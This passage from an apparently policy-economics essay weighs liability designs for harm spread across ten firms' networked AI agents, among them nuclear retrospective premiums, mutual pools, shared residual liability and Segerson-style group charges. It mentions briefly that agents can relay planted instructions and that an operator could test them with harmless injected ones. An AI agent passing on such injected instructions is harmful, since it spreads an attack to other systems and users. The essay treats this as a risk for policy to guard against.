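American nuclear operators share a larger liability among far fewer members. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, every operator pays part of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident. The scheme covers 95 reactors, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the combined total of the insurance and retrospective premiums at up to $15.5 billion.

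On its own, the shared layer gives an operator little reason to be careful. According to a 2018 edition of the same briefing, all large reactors pay equal shares of the excess. Extra care that prevents $1 million of expected loss in this layer therefore saves the owner of a single reactor about $10,500, and a company with 20 reactors about $210,000.

No accident has ever reached the shared layer, so the owners of the 95 reactors have not yet had to pay for someone else's accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal costs, when $140 million of first-layer cover was available.

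Operators have other reasons to watch one another. They share a reputation, and the industry's own institute inspects plants. They also share the cost of damage to the plants themselves. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to carry insurance for cleaning up their sites after an accident, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. The only company that sells this insurance, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by the operators. It requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums.

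A reactor operator that ignores the inspectors risks losing its insurance. It would then have to shut down, because the law requires cover and only one seller offers it. The threat also works because reactors are few, impossible to hide and very expensive to abandon. A deployers' pool would need a similar threat of expulsion.

Even in a small group, collecting money after an accident is risky because some members may be unable to pay. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the insurance rules for reactors after limited liability companies began to own them. Such a company may own little besides its reactor, which is worth least just after a nuclear accident. If the ten deployers split a $100 million bill equally after an incident, each would owe $10 million, and the solvent members would have to cover for any that couldn't pay. Collecting in advance avoids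 this problem but takes time. Even if all ten lapsed and each contributed $540,000 a year, the pool would need more than 18 years to save $100 million.

### Pools for AI companies

Afroze proposes three pools modelled on the shipping clubs, one each for financial services, healthcare and human resources. Companies above a certain size that sell or deploy AI systems would have to join. For example, a company that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year would be a member. A published formula would raise contributions with the number of people affected and lower them for good safety practice. Each pool could suspend the cover of a member that fell below its standards.

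Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault or working out each company's share. This would have helped the guesthouse owner, because Afroze's pools would cover purely financial losses and she could show that booking agents caused hers. But the travel business would first need to have a pool. Pools organised by sector suit the harm from a biased hiring tool better than harm that starts with one sector's agents and ends with another's. Size thresholds would also leave out small deployers, whose agents can pass on a planted instruction as easily as larger deployers' agents can.

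Sharing losses in a mutual creates moral hazard for the individual member, because it reduces the member's saving from compliance to $45,000. Afroze says the opposite, that a mutual avoids moral hazard because everyone pays when one member has a large loss. The better safeguard in the proposal is that the pool, after paying the victims, could recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the failure.

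Suppose nine of the ten deployers comply and one lapses, which puts the yearly risk at 1.5 per cent. If the pool can prove the breach in a quarter of the incidents it pays for and recovers the full $100 million, lapsing costs that deployer an expected $337,500 a year, so it would comply. If the deployer has only $20 million, the expected cost falls to $67,500 and it wouldn't comply. The pool still has to trace the breach, but unlike a victim, it can require members to keep records before an incident.

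*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) addresses disasters too large for any one company to pay for. A leading AI developer that caused such a disaster would pay what it could, and the other leading developers would cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was. The proposal is modeled on state funds that make surviving insurers pay an insolvent insurer's claims. Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and perhaps forming mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have.

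The example of the ten deployers shows where this would work. Suppose each has $20 million, and a deployer that investigators trace owes the whole $100 million. That deployer pays its $20 million, and the other nine split the remaining $80 million, paying about $8.9 million each. The table gives the yearly value of one deployer's compliance.

| Attribution probability | Saving to the deployer itself | Saving to the other nine together | Total |
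|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

With perfect tracing, the other nine deployers together gain twice what one deployer's compliance costs, so they could afford to pay for it. With tracing at 0.25, the total benefit to all ten is less than the $200,000 cost, so even perfectly organised rivals wouldn't pay. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme "loses its bite" if companies are rarely found liable. Like the insurance mandate that Trout proposes for developers, it suits a disaster traced to one developer's model better than harm from interactions between several companies' agents.

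Monitoring rivals also invites free-riding. With perfect tracing, each of the nine gains about $44,000 when the tenth complies. An inspection that cost $60,000 and secured compliance would be well worth it to the nine together, but none of them would pay for it alone. They would need a common inspectorate, which is why Friedman's suggestion of a mutual is more promising than rivals monitoring each other.

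Friedman would estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measure how much a company does, so they wouldn't change if a developer trained its models to resist planted instructions. To reward care, the formula would have to include safety test results.

Making rivals share the damages that a company cannot pay could make the company less careful. Friedman's main answer is that rivals pay only after the company has exhausted its own resources, when victims would otherwise bear the remaining loss. But letting a leading developer fail might be a mistake if less scrupulous companies then bought its assets and hired its staff. Friedman therefore considers having rivals pay before the company's resources run out, and treating those payments as loans that the company must repay.

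Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares existing compensation schemes as models for AI harms that cross borders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes paid people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, even in countries with weak courts. Tran thinks the no-fault principle could carry over to AI, but has doubts about who would fund it. Governments had a strong public reason to back vaccines, whereas public backing for commercial AI could let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Public funding would not encourage care either, because if taxpayers financed the ten deployers' pool, a deployer would save nothing by complying.

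Tran's other main comparison is with international nuclear agreements, which make a reactor's operator liable for an accident whoever else contributed to it, so victims know whom to claim from. Under the Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member countries jointly. But a reactor operator is usually a large company, while the company that deploys an AI system may be a start-up. Countries also argued about whether cautious states should pay for mismanagement elsewhere, and a careful AI deployer might similarly object to paying for a careless one. And people know when a reactor has had an accident, whereas a fund for AI would first need a definition of an "AI incident".

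### Sending every member the whole bill

In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson considered pollution such as fertiliser washing off many farms into one lake, where a regulator can measure the total but not each farm's contribution. She proposed charging every farm according to the pollution in the lake, at a rate equal to the full damage that a little more pollution does. Each farm then pays the whole cost of what it adds, without the regulator having to trace it.

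Under this charge, each of the ten deployers would owe $100 million after any incident linked to the group. By complying, a deployer would save an expected 0.005 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $450,000 a year, more than twice the cost of complying. Complying saves each deployer money whatever the others do, so no deployer has to trust the others, and there is no tipping point. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule out the charge, because the ten payments total $1 billion.

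That total is also a problem, because even when all ten comply there is a 1 per cent chance of an incident each year, so each deployer expects to pay $900,000 a year. A fixed rebate could correct this. If each deployer received $810,000 a year whatever happened, its expected net payment would be $90,000, the same as in the pool, and it would still save $450,000 by complying.

| Yearly amounts for one deployer | Individual liability for a tenth | Pool with equal contributions | Charge for the full loss | The same charge with a rebate |
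|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from compliance | $12,500 | $45,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Expected net payment if all comply | $25,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Expected net payment if all lapse | $150,000 | $540,000 | $5.4 million | $4.59 million |

The rebates would need $8.1 million a year in funding, while incidents that could be linked to a fully compliant group would occur about once every 111 years. A government might pay rebates for several decades before it sent ten bills for $100 million, and half of the companies might no longer exist by then.

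Few small deployers could pay such a bill anyway. A deployer with $20 million would save at most $90,000 a year by complying, so it would not comply. A charge smaller than the loss could still work, since $44.4 million per deployer is enough to make compliance worth $200,000. That charge would also reduce the expected payment to $400,000 a year when all comply, but it is more than twice what this deployer has.

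Segerson's idea works better for something a regulator can measure often and in small amounts. Suppose the operator of the deployers' network regularly sends harmless planted instructions and counts how many reach the other end, but cannot see which agents passed them on. Each deployer that lapses raises the share that arrive by ten percentage points. If every deployer pays $25,000 a year for each point above the level that ten careful agents would produce, one lapse costs each of them $250,000. All ten comply, and if the count is accurate they pay nothing. The regulator can impose the charge without waiting for a disaster, and the bills are small enough to collect.

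Charging the whole group only makes sense if the operator can't test agents one at a time. If it can, it could identify the careless deployer and fine it alone, which is simpler and fairer. A group charge on a measured total seems to fit best when agents share a rate limit on a network and can hide how much of the traffic is theirs.

### Laboratories and the Everglades

Economists have tested group charges in the laboratory, mostly with students who play polluting firms for small sums of money. Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, found that groups came close to the pollution target when each member paid for every unit above it. Fining every member a fixed amount for a missed target worked much worse, because a player who expects the others to miss the target anyway has no reason to cut back. Even when the group's total was right, some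 players cut back more than their efficient share, partly making up for others who cut back less.

How well a group charge works depends heavily on its details. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas compared several versions in 2005, in an experiment where the pollution harmed the polluters themselves. A plain charge for exceeding the target performed well. A version that also paid the players when pollution fell below the target left the group worse off than no policy, and its results varied widely.

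This second version is riskier when participants can talk to one another. Poe and others reported in 2004 that players who could discuss their plans cut pollution well below the efficient level to collect the payments. The same could happen on the deployers' network. If each of the ten deployers received $25,000 for every percentage point below the target, they would collect $250,000 between them for one point, and together they would be willing to spend up to that much on an improvement priced at $25,000. A charge with no bonus removes this temptation, so it looks like the safer choice for companies that talk to one another.

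These experiments support the idea that people respond to a group charge even when nobody can see what each person does. They are weaker evidence about companies facing a rare $100 million bill, because the players received their results after every round and had many rounds to learn.

The closest thing to a real group charge is probably Florida's tax on farmland south of Lake Okeechobee, where drainage from sugar cane and vegetable fields carries phosphorus into the Everglades. The tax began in 1994 at $24.89 an acre and was due to rise in steps to $35. Landowners could earn credits against the increases if phosphorus leaving the whole area fell by more than the required 25 per cent. The reduction has averaged roughly 50 per cent over the years.

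It is hard to credit the tax with this success. The state also required each farm to have a permit, follow approved practices and monitor its own drainage, so it could hold a careless farm individually responsible. And the tax was much weaker than the charge Segerson proposed. When one farm cut its phosphorus, the credit was spread over every acre in the area, and the farm received only the part that fell on its own land, much as a member of the pool gets back only a fraction of the benefit it creates. The collective target may still have encouraged farmers to learn from one another and put pressure on laggards, but we can't tell from the reduction alone.

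Florida's group was also unusually easy to define, because the farms were mapped, their owners paid property tax, and they could not move their land to another state.

### Paying for a careless neighbour

If nine deployers comply and one lapses, each careful deployer's expected payment rises by $45,000 a year in the pool and by $450,000 under the full charge. A careful deployer may reasonably object to paying either amount for another's lapse. The pool is easier to defend because a contribution resembles an insurance premium and the money goes to victims. Most of the money from a full charge would go elsewhere, since the victims need only $100 million of the $1 billion.

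A regulator could excuse any deployer that proved it had complied. This would restore fairness and keep the incentive to comply, but it would turn the group charge into a fault rule with the burden of proof on the deployers, similar to the rule the court applied to the two hunters in *Summers v. Tice*. It would also require reliable evidence of how each deployer behaved. A group charge without this defence makes most sense where such evidence doesn't exist, but it will also punish the largest number of innocent companies in those cases.

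Group payments may also give members a reason to conceal incidents together. If they can hide that an incident came from their network, they save $100 million in total under the pool and $1 billion under the full charge. They might agree to delete logs or not to investigate. Competition authorities face a similar problem with price-fixing cartels and often let the first member to confess go free. The same offer could work here, as long as the member that confessed had not caused the incident to ruin its rivals. An outsider that wanted to damage all ten deployers would also have a reason to cause an incident, and a full charge would multiply the harm it could do.

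### When competitors inspect one another

A pool that can inspect and expel its members gives competitors power over one another. In a pool of ten deployers, nine could use a safety rule to expel one that charges less, or members could exchange prices while discussing risk. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, American antitrust agencies asked in February 2026 for comments on possible new guidance for collaboration among competitors, after withdrawing their 2000 guidelines.

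Friedman thinks existing antitrust law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but favors writing an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. Afroze would give pools qualified immunity. Such arrangements have lasted in shipping, although the European Commission has investigated the clubs' agreements more than once.

An exemption should probably cover less than the companies would like. The ten deployers need to agree on a constraint, pay for inspections and penalise breaches, but they don't need to discuss prices. Members would find it harder to expel a rival on a pretext if the inspectors worked for the pool rather than for any member, and if there were a right of appeal to a regulator. The regulator should also be able to demand stricter rules than the members would vote for.

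### Who belongs to the group?

The shipping clubs can exclude a bad ship, but they can't stop it from sailing. The *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026), from the German insurance broker Georg Duncker, describes a growing "dark fleet" of ageing ships outside the main clubs, which raises concerns about safety and about oil spills that no insurer will pay for. Expelling the worst members improves a pool's results, but it improves safety only if those members then stop operating or find equally strict cover.

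Agents can leave a group far more easily than ships can. They can also make it unclear who belongs to the group. If anonymous agents use the same network, the ten deployers can argue that one of those agents caused an incident. Suppose this reduces the chance of linking an incident to the group from 0.9 to 0.35. Requiring compliance would then save the members $1.75 million a year and cost them $2 million, so they would vote against it. If the law also made them pay for incidents caused by the anonymous agents, some members would leave the group and operate anonymously.

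A group charge also depends on how the law counts members. If each registered company owes the full $100 million after an incident, ten companies could reduce their total bill from $1 billion to $100 million by merging, or perhaps by arranging on paper for one company to deploy all their agents. A rebate of $810,000 a year for each member would instead attract companies that exist only to collect it and close when an incident happens. Equal contributions to a pool are also easy to exploit, since a company with a thousand agents would pay no more than a company with one. The shipping clubs rely heavily on tonnage, which is hard to fake. The nearest equivalent for agents may be the number of messages or transactions, if somebody trustworthy counts them.

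The full charge can far exceed the losses a newcomer adds. Suppose each careful deployer accounts for a tenth of the 1 per cent risk that remains when all ten comply. Each one adds about $90,000 a year to the losses that investigators can link to the group, but expects to pay $900,000. A useful agent that earned $500,000 a year would therefore not join.

Many of these difficulties would ease if the law charged the network's operator instead, putting it in the position of Holmstrom's outside owner. Suppose the operator owed the $100 million after any incident linked to its network and could pay it. Each deployer's compliance would then save the operator $450,000 a year, giving it good reason to admit only deployers that keep the constraint, to check on them and to demand deposits. The operator would also decide whether to admit anonymous agents, and would be liable for any incidents they caused.

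Competition would do less damage here than it did among insurers. A rival operator that admitted careless deployers would save each of them $200,000 a year but would have to charge each about $450,000 more to cover its own expected losses. It could undercut the strict operator only if it didn't expect to pay for those losses, so the law would have to make operators hold enough money or insurance to cover them. That is a much smaller task than checking every deployer's assets.

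This arrangement needs an operator, which a marketplace or a closed messaging service has. Agents that find each other on the open internet, using a protocol anyone can implement, have no operator, so any charge on the group would fall on whichever members were easiest to find.
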